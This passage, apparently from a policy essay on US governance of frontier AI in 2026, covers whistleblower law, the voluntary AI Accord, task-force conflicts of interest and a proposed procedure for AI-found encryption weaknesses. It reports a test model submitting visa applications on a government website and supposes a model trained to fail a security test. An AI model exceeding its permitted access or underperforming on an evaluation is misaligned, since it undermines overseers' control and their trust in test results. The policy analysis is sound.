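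The NSA employee isn't covered by that act. Under a 1998 law for intelligence staff, he can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's director then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. But an urgent concern must involve an intelligence activity, so this route depends on the same unsettled question as the committees' right to hear about the benchmark. It also excludes disagreements over policy, so he could report the missing runs but not argue that the threshold was too high.

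Officials don't always meet the deadlines. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised him that it wasn't an "urgent concern". After a public fight, the committees received it more than six weeks after the officer had filed it. Trump fired the inspector general the next spring. Intelligence staff who suffer retaliation can ask inspectors general to review their cases, but they generally can't sue.

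Several laws protect the company employee, but each covers only some disclosures. California's SB 53 protects her if her job involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. She can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the act doesn't protect her if she goes to a journalist. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission accepts tips about companies that mislead investors, and its rules forbid employers from using nondisclosure agreements to block them. Federal trade-secrets law lets her tell a government official or a lawyer in confidence about a suspected crime.

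None of these laws lets her reveal classified test results to someone without the right clearance. If she learned that her company had trained the model to fail the NSA's test, she could tell California's attorney general about the training but not about the classified score that revealed it. She could report both to the NSA's inspector general. But the 1998 law's route to Congress covers only agency employees and contractors, and a company that volunteers a model may not count as a contractor. Congress could fix this by extending the route to anyone who lawfully learns about a classified AI test.

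## Agreements between the White House and AI companies

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but most of what AI companies have promised the White House isn't law. If one of the six companies that signed the Accord in September never hired the outside auditor it promised, an employee who noticed might have no legal violation to report.

### Why officials make deals

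The White House and AI companies can reach agreements quickly. Trump and the companies' leaders signed the Accord on the day they met, while the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, had been in a House committee since July. Officials can also get promises they have no statutory authority to demand, and the parties can revise an agreement when new models make it out of date.

Officials also need to learn from the companies, which know their models far better than the government. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the administration's AI task force. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that keeps the government informed without holding developers back. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the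 New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work if the government and other major stakeholders take part.

Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He has pointed to that agency and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk through dialogue, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But banks talk to Federal Reserve examiners knowing that the examiners can demand their records and penalise them, a power that nobody overseeing the Accord has over an AI company.

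Companies may also not know what they have to do. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The task force responded that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) noted that the task force's statement gave no penalty or means of enforcement. Six days later the task force adopted its charter, which reportedly includes studying whether the law should require such reports, so a company reading both documents couldn't tell whether it had to report a minor incident.

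Hospitals, smaller AI companies and ordinary customers had no part in the Accord, although they would suffer if it failed. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the meeting, but he cannot commit the House to anything. Trump said he would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the agreement.

The arrangement also depends on goodwill, which may not outlast a change of president. In 2023 President Biden got voluntary promises from AI companies on security testing, information sharing and ways to detect AI-generated content. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported a year later that companies had made some progress on testing and cybersecurity but had more work to do on publishing their systems' capabilities and letting outsiders report problems. Those two promises would have helped outsiders check whether companies were keeping the others. After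 Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said they would.

### The four layers of the Accord

The signatories are Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Nvidia is best known for the chips the others use to train their models. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed.

Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

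1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

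The design is sensible in having a colleague check each engineer's work, an outsider check them both, and directors who should hear about it if either check fails. But each layer depends on the company, which writes the controls and pays the auditor, much as under the state audit laws. "Independent" directors may also owe their seats to the person they are supposed to restrain. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its board.

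The companies were already taking some of these steps, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) found no formal enforcement mechanism in it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the AP that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

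The Accord might still have some legal effect through consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that mislead consumers, and it has often sued companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes. If an AI company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its model when none had, the FTC could probably sue it too. A case over a broken promise to the president would be weaker, because the FTC would have to show that the promise misled consumers about something that mattered to them.

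The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warned that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Agreeing on better tests may help everybody, but agreeing to release models more slowly may be a way for competitors to protect their profits.

### The Force, and what is due by January

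The Super Intelligence Force, the task force Clayton leads, has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The reported charter lists the venture capitalist David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as "external participants".

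The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from Trump's announcement of the Force on 4 October, or on 12 February if they run from the adoption of the charter on 15 October, as Stan (2026) counts them in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

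At its first meeting, the Force decided to commission a separate risk report from the president's science advisers. It also planned for Michael to build a system that AI companies would use to warn the government of breaches and other problems. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the Accord. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

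On 3 December, officials met the six companies and set dates for some of the companies' promises, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). The next table includes those dates and the promises that still have none.

| Promise | Deadline | Who could tell if a company broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Anyone, if the announcement is public |
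| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Employees |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The company's managers; outsiders only if it has to name the auditor |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | The company and its auditor |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee | 31 January 2027, as an aim | The directors |
| Prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | None | The company, from its logs; the victim, if it notices |
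| Fix the problems that the checks find | None | The internal team and the auditor |
| Meet the other companies to set standards | None | The other companies |

A member of the public could check only the first promise without help, and the announcement wouldn't show whether the process worked. The companies could easily let the public check several others by publishing the auditor's name, the minimum standards and the dates of board meetings, none of which would help anyone attack a model.

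The White House said the companies "committed" to the standards, but only that they "will aim to" have their board committees meet, so a company whose committee hasn't met by the end of January won't have broken a commitment. The auditors are due a month before the standards. That may be useful if they help to write the standards, but they would then be partly checking their own work later.

The visa applications show why victims can't be relied on to detect stray AI agents. Nobody processed the applications, and the public account begins with Anthropic's disclosure to the State Department, about five months after the first one. If a large government department can miss an agent on its own website, a small business probably will too.

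### An advantage for those who were invited

A company that officials invited to hear about the August framework knows what secure environment and access logs the review requires, so it can prepare them before its model is ready. A company that wasn't invited would have to delay its launch to prepare them, or go without a review that customers may come to expect. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could also object to draft terms that didn't suit them.

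The administration could defend this by pointing out that few companies can build a model near the threshold. It makes sense to test a new procedure on the companies that will use it first, and a small developer loses little if it never qualifies. In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), Ferguson also called competition among developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. If he is right, a few weeks' head start won't decide who wins the market. But falling costs also mean that more companies will soon reach the threshold, and they will need to know the rules beforehand.

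The choice of trusted partners is harder to defend because it gives some companies a direct advantage. In June, GPT-5.6 went to about 20 approved companies 13 days before everybody else. Suppose two firms check banks' software for security flaws, and officials approve only one. In those 13 days, the approved firm can find flaws that its competitor would miss, show them to the competitor's customers, and sign contracts that last for years. Officials may have refused the other firm for a good reason, such as weak protection against theft. But without published criteria, that firm can't find out what to fix before the next model arrives.

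Companies often give favoured customers early access, and nobody expects them to publish their criteria. Government involvement could make the choice fairer, for example if officials insist on including a rural hospital that sales departments would have passed over. But a customer that the government turns down may lose early access to every covered model, while one turned down by a single developer can try another.

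Officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners without revealing who the partners are. They could require an applicant to run or defend important systems, keep the model secure, and report the flaws it finds to the people who can repair them. If more applicants qualified than the developer could safely supply, officials could hold a lottery and reserve some places for small operators. They would give anyone they refused the reason in writing.

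### The investigator who is also a vice chair

Ferguson's agency, the FTC, is investigating companies whose cooperation the Force needs. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests models, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026). A company might hire an organisation like METR as its outside evaluator under the Accord.

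As vice chair, Ferguson helps run a body that Trump created to keep America ahead in AI. He might treat a company leniently because a lawsuit would reflect badly on the White House and its Accord. A company might also agree to whatever the Force asks because Ferguson can decide whether to sue it. Outsiders can't rule out either possibility, and even a company that is treated fairly may suspect that it isn't.

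The same problem could weaken the incident-reporting system. The Force plans a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, and its members would include the FTC and the Justice Department. A company that reports a breach early may be giving evidence to the agencies that would investigate it. The AI Incident Reporting Act would limit the use of such reports against the company, but Congress hasn't passed it.

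Ferguson's position has a reasonable defence. His agency opened the investigation before the Force existed. The Force is also supposed to work out how existing liability laws apply to AI, and he enforces some of those laws. His public remarks have also been fairly tough on developers. He said in September that the people who instruct AI agents should be liable for the harm those agents cause, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. The title of Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026) quotes him on AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while supporting new regulation.

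At a Senate hearing in April, six months before he joined a White House task force, Ferguson denied that White House officials had asked him to take up or drop cases. He said he had discussed policy questions before the FTC with White House advisers, but declined to comment on any discussions with Trump (summarised in Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). The commission also had no Democrats who could object, because Trump had fired both in 2025, leaving Ferguson and one other Republican. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch 2026) described what followed the Supreme Court case over those firings as "the remaking of an independent commission".

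Federal ethics law wouldn't necessarily make Ferguson step aside, because it mainly deals with officials' own money and private relationships, not with conflicts between two public jobs. He could recuse himself from the investigation, but with only two commissioners, that would leave one person to decide whether to sue. It would be better for him to stay out of the Force's dealings with any company under investigation. FTC staff could still give the Force written advice on the law.

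Other members have conflicts too. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in AI companies. Michael and Hegseth run parts of a department that buys AI models, and Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic went to court. A public list of the companies and decisions each member is recused from would show whether they have dealt with these conflicts.

### When advisers have to meet in public

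Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to limit the hidden influence of outside advisers. The act applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group to get collective advice, unless every member is a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee. The group needs a charter, a fairly balanced membership and detailed minutes. It must hold open meetings, though it can meet in private to discuss secrets or other protected matters. The group normally expires after two years unless the government renews it.

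In 2001 President George W. Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to lead a task force on energy policy. Its official members were all in government, but it consulted energy executives and lobbyists before publishing its recommendations that May. The conservative group Judicial Watch and the environmental group Sierra Club sued for its records, arguing that the outsiders had participated so fully that they were in effect members. They relied on a 1993 ruling about Hillary Clinton's health-care task force, in which an appeals court suggested that a consultant who regularly attended meetings and fully participated could count as a member.

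The trial judge ordered the government to hand over information about who had taken part. In 2004 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the appeals court, holding that judges must consider the burden such demands place on the president and vice president, even if neither has claimed executive privilege. The next year the appeals court ordered the judge to dismiss the case. It ruled that an outsider counts as a committee member only if they can vote on the committee's decisions, or veto them if the committee works by consensus.

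The ruling lets a company attend every meeting and draft every recommendation without triggering the act, as long as it has no vote. Some limit on who counts as a member was reasonable, because if influence alone were enough, a single persuasive lobbyist could turn an internal meeting into a public one, and officials might stop asking for outside advice. In 2007, when the policy was six years old, the Washington Post obtained a list of the task force's contacts. Cheney's staff had held about 40 meetings with interest groups, most of them from energy industries, before they met environmental groups.

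The act's coverage of the Super Intelligence Force therefore depends on whether Sacks and Rice can vote or veto. If they can, and they aren't regular federal employees, the act should apply. If they only give advice, it probably doesn't, however often they attend. The act also exempts committees that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets up or uses, if the director, Clayton, determines that national security prevents compliance. Trump created the Force himself, so the exemption may not fit, but the Force's chair could try to use it.

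The Accord meetings are a closer case. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that officials don't "utilize" a private group under the act merely by listening to it. The six companies can keep the public out if they meet on their own to set standards. But if Clayton's working group regularly called them together to get joint recommendations, they would look much more like an advisory committee. Officials could avoid this by asking each company for its own opinion.

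The president's council of science advisers is the easiest case because many of its members are outsiders. According to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team*, Sacks and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, lead the council, whose members include Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Both men signed the Accord, and the council will now assess "model control and accountability" for the Force. Huang also advises the president on AI, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The members' expertise is useful, but the public should be able to attend when the council adopts its report. Because subcommittees can do most of the drafting in private, the council should also publish who wrote each part and who recused themselves.

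### Minutes, contact logs and an end date

The Force could publish its charter, its full membership, and whether each outsider has a vote without waiting for a court to decide that the act applies. It could also publish minutes that record decisions and disagreements, leaving out classified passages. The White House has already released an account of the first meeting, so the remaining question is how complete these accounts should be.

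If the Commerce Department phoned a company and asked it to wait, minutes wouldn't cover the call. Officials would need to keep a contact log, as one White House office already does. Since 1993, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews draft regulations, has had to disclose its meetings with outsiders about rules under review. An AI log could list the date, the people involved, the model discussed, anything officials asked for, and their legal authority for asking.

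Companies might speak less freely if every call were logged, but the log could omit what they said about a model's weaknesses, and officials could withhold an entry until the model's release. The log would also protect companies that behaved properly. A developer accused of agreeing with competitors to slow down could point to an entry showing that the government had proposed the slowdown.

The arrangements need an end date. Under the Accord, it "may make sense" to turn the promises into law "over time", which commits nobody to a date. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the House draft bill, objected that the Force has no durable strategy backed by Congress. Trump could close the Force when it delivers its report, unless Congress authorises it to continue. The government's part in the Accord could end on 31 January 2028, a year after the last of the December deadlines. A public account of what each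 company did would be due three months before that. The companies' promises should continue past the end date, so that the audits don't depend on Congress acting in time.

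## Handling discoveries too sensitive to publish

Logging a call about a new way to break encryption is riskier than logging one about a release date, because even naming the affected system may help an attacker. On 2 December 2026, the day before officials met the Accord companies, the NSA announced that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries of this kind. It did not name the companies or the systems.

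Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Related methods produce digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update comes from its maker. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most widely used methods, depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one yet, but a spy could copy encrypted files today and read them later if one is built. Governments are therefore adopting post-quantum methods, which should resist quantum computers too. American agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signing by the end of 2031, and most other systems by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

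### From 16 November to 30 November

Anthropic had published an earlier weakness without waiting. In July, one of its researchers, working with Mythos Preview, found a much faster attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature method that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering as a standard. Anthropic released the full technical details with working code and announced the result on a NIST forum the same day. The company estimated that breaking the smallest version of HAWK would take about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴ (The Hacker News, 2026), which is roughly 67 million times less work. Because HAWK was only a candidate, nobody had to repair anything before the details were published.

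The company was more cautious with its next results. On 16 November it sent several outside cryptographers findings about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The US government also received drafts. Two NIST standards that agencies are already adopting, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on certain lattice problems being hard to solve.

News of the findings got out before the papers were published. On Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about an upcoming "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" and said it would not endanger deployed systems. On Sunday Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, linked to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers. Many people took this as a sign of disaster, and Weis had to explain that the group was independent and that his post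 wasn't an announcement (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026)). On Monday two House Democrats, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and three federal bodies, which did not include the NSA.

Anthropic published four papers that evening. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For a lattice made of a fixed number of pieces of size n, the algorithm's work grows roughly like n^(log n), much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. As a simplified illustration, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², but n^(log₂ n) only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

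That formula leaves out factors that are enormous here. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still impractical. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding pieces, so stronger versions don't have the larger n that would favour the new attack. The group advised organisations to continue moving to the standards, since delay would leave them with systems that a far smaller quantum computer could break. But it expected somebody to improve the attack soon.

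Fourteen days of private review gave the public an independent verdict on the day of publication but did less to prevent the panic beforehand. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had received a copy, asking why it was up to "random folks like me" to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Anthropic could have said publicly on Friday, without revealing its method, that deployed systems were safe.

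### Two statements on 2 December

Two days later the NSA said that AI companies had reported new findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It said the findings, together with quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. It told the operators of the government's classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately.

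The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented the two statements as a disagreement between agencies, though the NSA had signed both. It also quoted Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who thought the statements were "answering different questions". Attackers may be unable to break most encryption today but still be collecting encrypted files that they expect to read in ten years.

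Povolny is probably right that the statements are compatible. But the joint statement only rules out a threat that is both immediate and widespread. A threat that was immediate but narrow, or widespread but years away, would also fit the wording, and the owner of a hospital network would want to know which it was.

The NSA's accompanying guidance doesn't settle this. The agency told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that commonly protect websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the government doesn't currently approve any of those methods for national security systems, and that the agency didn't claim anyone had broken them. The NSA also left the lattice standards unchanged and suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, operators should isolate and monitor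 systems they can't fix immediately.

Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare, publicly backed the advice. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, was blunter in a post quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." He also told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was compromised, which went well beyond the official statements. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, also went well beyond them, since no official had announced such a break.

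### The reported request to pause research

On 4 December the Turkish newspaper Sabah, citing the Financial Times and other outlets, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research or confine it to small teams (*NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi*, 2026). Sabah said that neither the agency nor the companies had officially confirmed the request.

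Few facts are confirmed. Officials have said on the record that more than one AI company disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and that they see no immediate and widespread threat. Prince has confirmed that Cloudflare received a briefing. The weakness itself remains unconfirmed, since no independent cryptographer has publicly vouched for the discoveries.

Several other claims come from unnamed people. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published (Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Sabah reports the same and adds that the common 2,048-bit version of RSA faces no urgent risk and that the briefed companies wanted more detail. So far, the request to pause also rests on unnamed sources.

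Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the public doesn't know which companies made the disclosures or which algorithms they affect. The public also doesn't know what an attacker would need, when the details will come out, whether either company agreed to pause, or whether the NSA may use the discoveries itself.

If the report is accurate, the agency probably asked for a pause because it had no simple way to order one. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which normally excludes a theorem that a company proves with its own money. The order also bars them from classifying basic research that isn't clearly related to national security.

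Restricting the work to a few people for a few weeks could be sensible, because a thief who copied an unpublished attack from a laboratory's computers could use it before anyone had repaired the vulnerable systems. Pausing the research completely would do more harm, because research that finds weaknesses also helps people choose replacements. Three of Anthropic's four papers, for example, strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, a slower alternative to the kind in the NIST standards. The MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because that is how people come to trust it.

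A pause at two American companies also wouldn't stop anyone else. On 23 November researchers published a way to make a theoretical quantum attack on RSA more efficient with AI's help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. The review group also mentioned a separate line of attack on structured lattices that builds on a mathematical result from OpenAI. With so many people working on the same problems, officials should expect someone else to eventually find a weakness that has been kept secret.

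### What secrecy protects, and what it hides

In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, found a flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses. An attacker could have used it to send a bank's customers to a fake site. Kaminsky privately told the main software makers, and they released fixes together on 8 July. He asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the details for a month, to give network operators time to install the fixes.

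Some experts thought Kaminsky was exaggerating. One of them, Thomas Ptacek, publicly changed his mind after Kaminsky explained the flaw to him privately. People who couldn't see the evidence could now rely on a known sceptic who had seen it. But on 21 July another researcher guessed much of the attack, and Ptacek's company accidentally posted an explanation it had prepared. The details had stayed secret for 13 days after the patches came out, which was useful but less time than Kaminsky had wanted.

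Longer secrets can do harm that nobody notices at the time. While IBM was designing an encryption standard for the US government in the 1970s, its engineers found a powerful general method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their design against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the method secret. Academics rediscovered and published it around 1990. Until then, users of the American standard had some protection, but designers of other ciphers didn't know what to defend against. FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable to the attack.

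The NSA also breaks codes and enters foreign networks, so it may want to exploit a weakness as well as fix it. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone might have stolen its attack tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Hackers published the tool in April, and in May criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

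There is no public evidence that the NSA is exploiting the December discoveries. Its advice to replace old methods quickly is weak evidence that it isn't, since an agency protecting an advantage would have reason to stay quiet. But it gave that advice mainly to operators of American government networks, who could switch to safer methods while foreign targets stayed exposed. An outsider who sees only the warning can't tell an honest repair effort from one that leaves the NSA with something to exploit.

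### Three earlier procedures

In 1978 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. After an outcry, it withdrew the order within a couple of months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked universities to discuss a less hostile arrangement, and the American Council on Education set up a study group. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could suggest changes or ask an author not to publish, but the author could refuse. If they disagreed, a five-member committee would advise them. The NSA director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. Davida, who belonged to the study group, dissented.

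A government supplier can find even a voluntary procedure hard to refuse. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed. A reviewer passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the next year.

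Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies and must issue a binding secrecy order if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can go to prison for up to two years. The order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. The inventor can appeal to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation.

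Secrecy orders can also go badly wrong. In 1987 officials imposed one on three Israeli researchers, including RSA co-inventor Adi Shamir, even though they had already presented their work publicly. The government soon withdrew it, reportedly with help from the NSA. Such orders apply only to work that someone tries to patent, so they would not cover a mathematical attack that a company planned to publish without patenting.

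The Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers software flaws that the government knows about and the maker doesn't. Under a charter published in 2017, representatives of ten departments and agencies decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for intelligence, military or police use. If they can't agree, they decide by majority vote. Most of the ten are civilian, including Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. But the NSA runs the secretariat, and flaws in NSA-approved cryptography go to the NSA first. Agreements with foreign partners or outside suppliers can also keep a flaw out of the process.

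| Procedure | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of academic papers | The author, after hearing from the NSA | None that binds the agency | A committee of five, which can only advise | No regular count |
| Patent secrecy orders | A defence agency, through the patent office | One year, renewable without limit | The Commerce Secretary | 6,057 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2022 |
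| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Ten departments and agencies, by majority if necessary | Five working days for agencies to respond; yearly review of flaws they keep | A dissenting agency can take it to the National Security Council; outsiders can't | 39 flaws disclosed in 2023, but not the number kept |

Officials had held back ten of the 39 disclosed flaws in earlier years, so the yearly reviews do sometimes lead to disclosure. Without knowing how many flaws are still held back, outsiders can't tell whether the 39 are most of the total or a small fraction.

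The charter fits the December discoveries imperfectly because it suits a flaw that one company can repair with an update. A weakness in an encryption method may affect thousands of products, some of which may be impossible to repair. The officials involved haven't disclosed whether they used the process. Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure told MeriTalk that the government needed a formal way to evaluate, disclose and respond to cryptographic weaknesses that AI uncovers.

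### A procedure with an expiry date

A better procedure could combine the author's right to disagree from the 1981 arrangement, the fixed term from patent law and the civilian majority from the vulnerabilities process. It would need seven steps.

1. A company or researcher submits the discovery to a small office at CISA and gets a dated receipt. Agencies must submit their own discoveries too. The office publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the contents but would no longer match if somebody altered them.
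2. The National Academy of Sciences picks at least three outside cryptographers to examine the file. They may publish a short verdict on how serious the weakness is, without the method.
3. Within ten working days a board votes to publish everything, to publish a warning without the method, or to keep the whole matter secret during repairs. CISA chairs it, and NIST, the NSA, the Treasury and the departments responsible for hospitals and energy each have a vote.
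4. Secrecy ends after 90 days unless the board votes again and gives written reasons. After a year, an extension also needs the agreement of most of the outside cryptographers.
5. The person or company that made the discovery can appeal to a cleared panel outside the agencies, which must answer within two weeks.
6. The board tells the relevant committees of Congress about each vote within seven days, including any dissent.
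7. Within 30 days after secrecy ends, the board publishes the dates, the votes, the reasons for any delay, and whether any agency already knew about the weakness.

No agency should be allowed to exploit a discovery that someone submitted for repair. The NSA would object that it might lose valuable intelligence on a foreign government. But companies sell to customers all over the world, and they would have good reason to stop reporting weaknesses if agencies exploited the ones they reported. If the agency had already found the same weakness, it would have to tell the board, and its inspector general could check the claim against its records.

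The ninety-day deadline forces a new decision, but the board doesn't have to publish everything at once. Ninety days may otherwise look too short, since agencies have until 2035 to replace some of their encryption. The board could name the affected system early, so that people know what to replace, and keep the method secret for longer. For some attacks, a company could prove its claim without revealing the method by reading a message that outsiders had encrypted with a test key. This wouldn't work for a theoretical attack like Anthropic's, which nobody can run.

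Outside experts may be hard to find. Many leading cryptographers aren't American, and some Americans would refuse a clearance because it would restrict what they could publish for life. For a discovery that isn't classified, a temporary confidentiality agreement would be enough, much as outside researchers examined Anthropic's papers before release. Kaminsky's secret leaked, so telling three or four experts about a weakness looks safer than telling 21 until it is fixed.

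### The December case under these rules

Anthropic's lattice papers would have been an easy case because there was nothing to repair. If the company had submitted them on 16 November, the board could have voted for full publication by the end of the month. When rumours spread on 27 November, CISA could have published the outside experts' verdict that deployed systems were safe.

On 2 December, the board would have issued one warning about the undisclosed discoveries instead of two. It would have told readers whether the discoveries were separate from those in Anthropic's papers, which users should act at once, and which could keep to their existing schedule. If even this information would have helped attackers, the board could have withheld it and had the outside experts confirm that it had good reason to. The NSA could still have sent its more detailed guidance to the operators of classified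 networks.

Officials first learned of the discoveries on an unknown date no later than 2 December, so a 90-day limit would run out by 2 March 2027. By then the board would have to publish the method or vote for more time, and the committees would have learned of the original decision months earlier. Walkinshaw and Thompson could then have asked about a particular weakness and vote, rather than about the general danger that AI might break encryption.

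Under the same rules, the NSA could still ask OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, but only in writing. It would have to cite any legal authority it had and limit the request to the research that endangered the repairs. The request would expire when the secrecy ended. The companies could consult the outside cryptographers before deciding, and either could refuse.

The public account should also list who received a briefing and when. Cloudflare's shares rose by more than 10% after the warning and Anthropic's by more than 5%, according to Tangermann. People at the briefed companies knew more than other investors. There is no evidence that anyone traded on secret information, but the dates would help regulators check.

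## Public reporting and public deliberation

The dates of the December briefings matter mainly to regulators. Most people want to know whether the government's policy on frontier models is sensible, and they have to argue about it without seeing some of the evidence.

### What people need in order to argue

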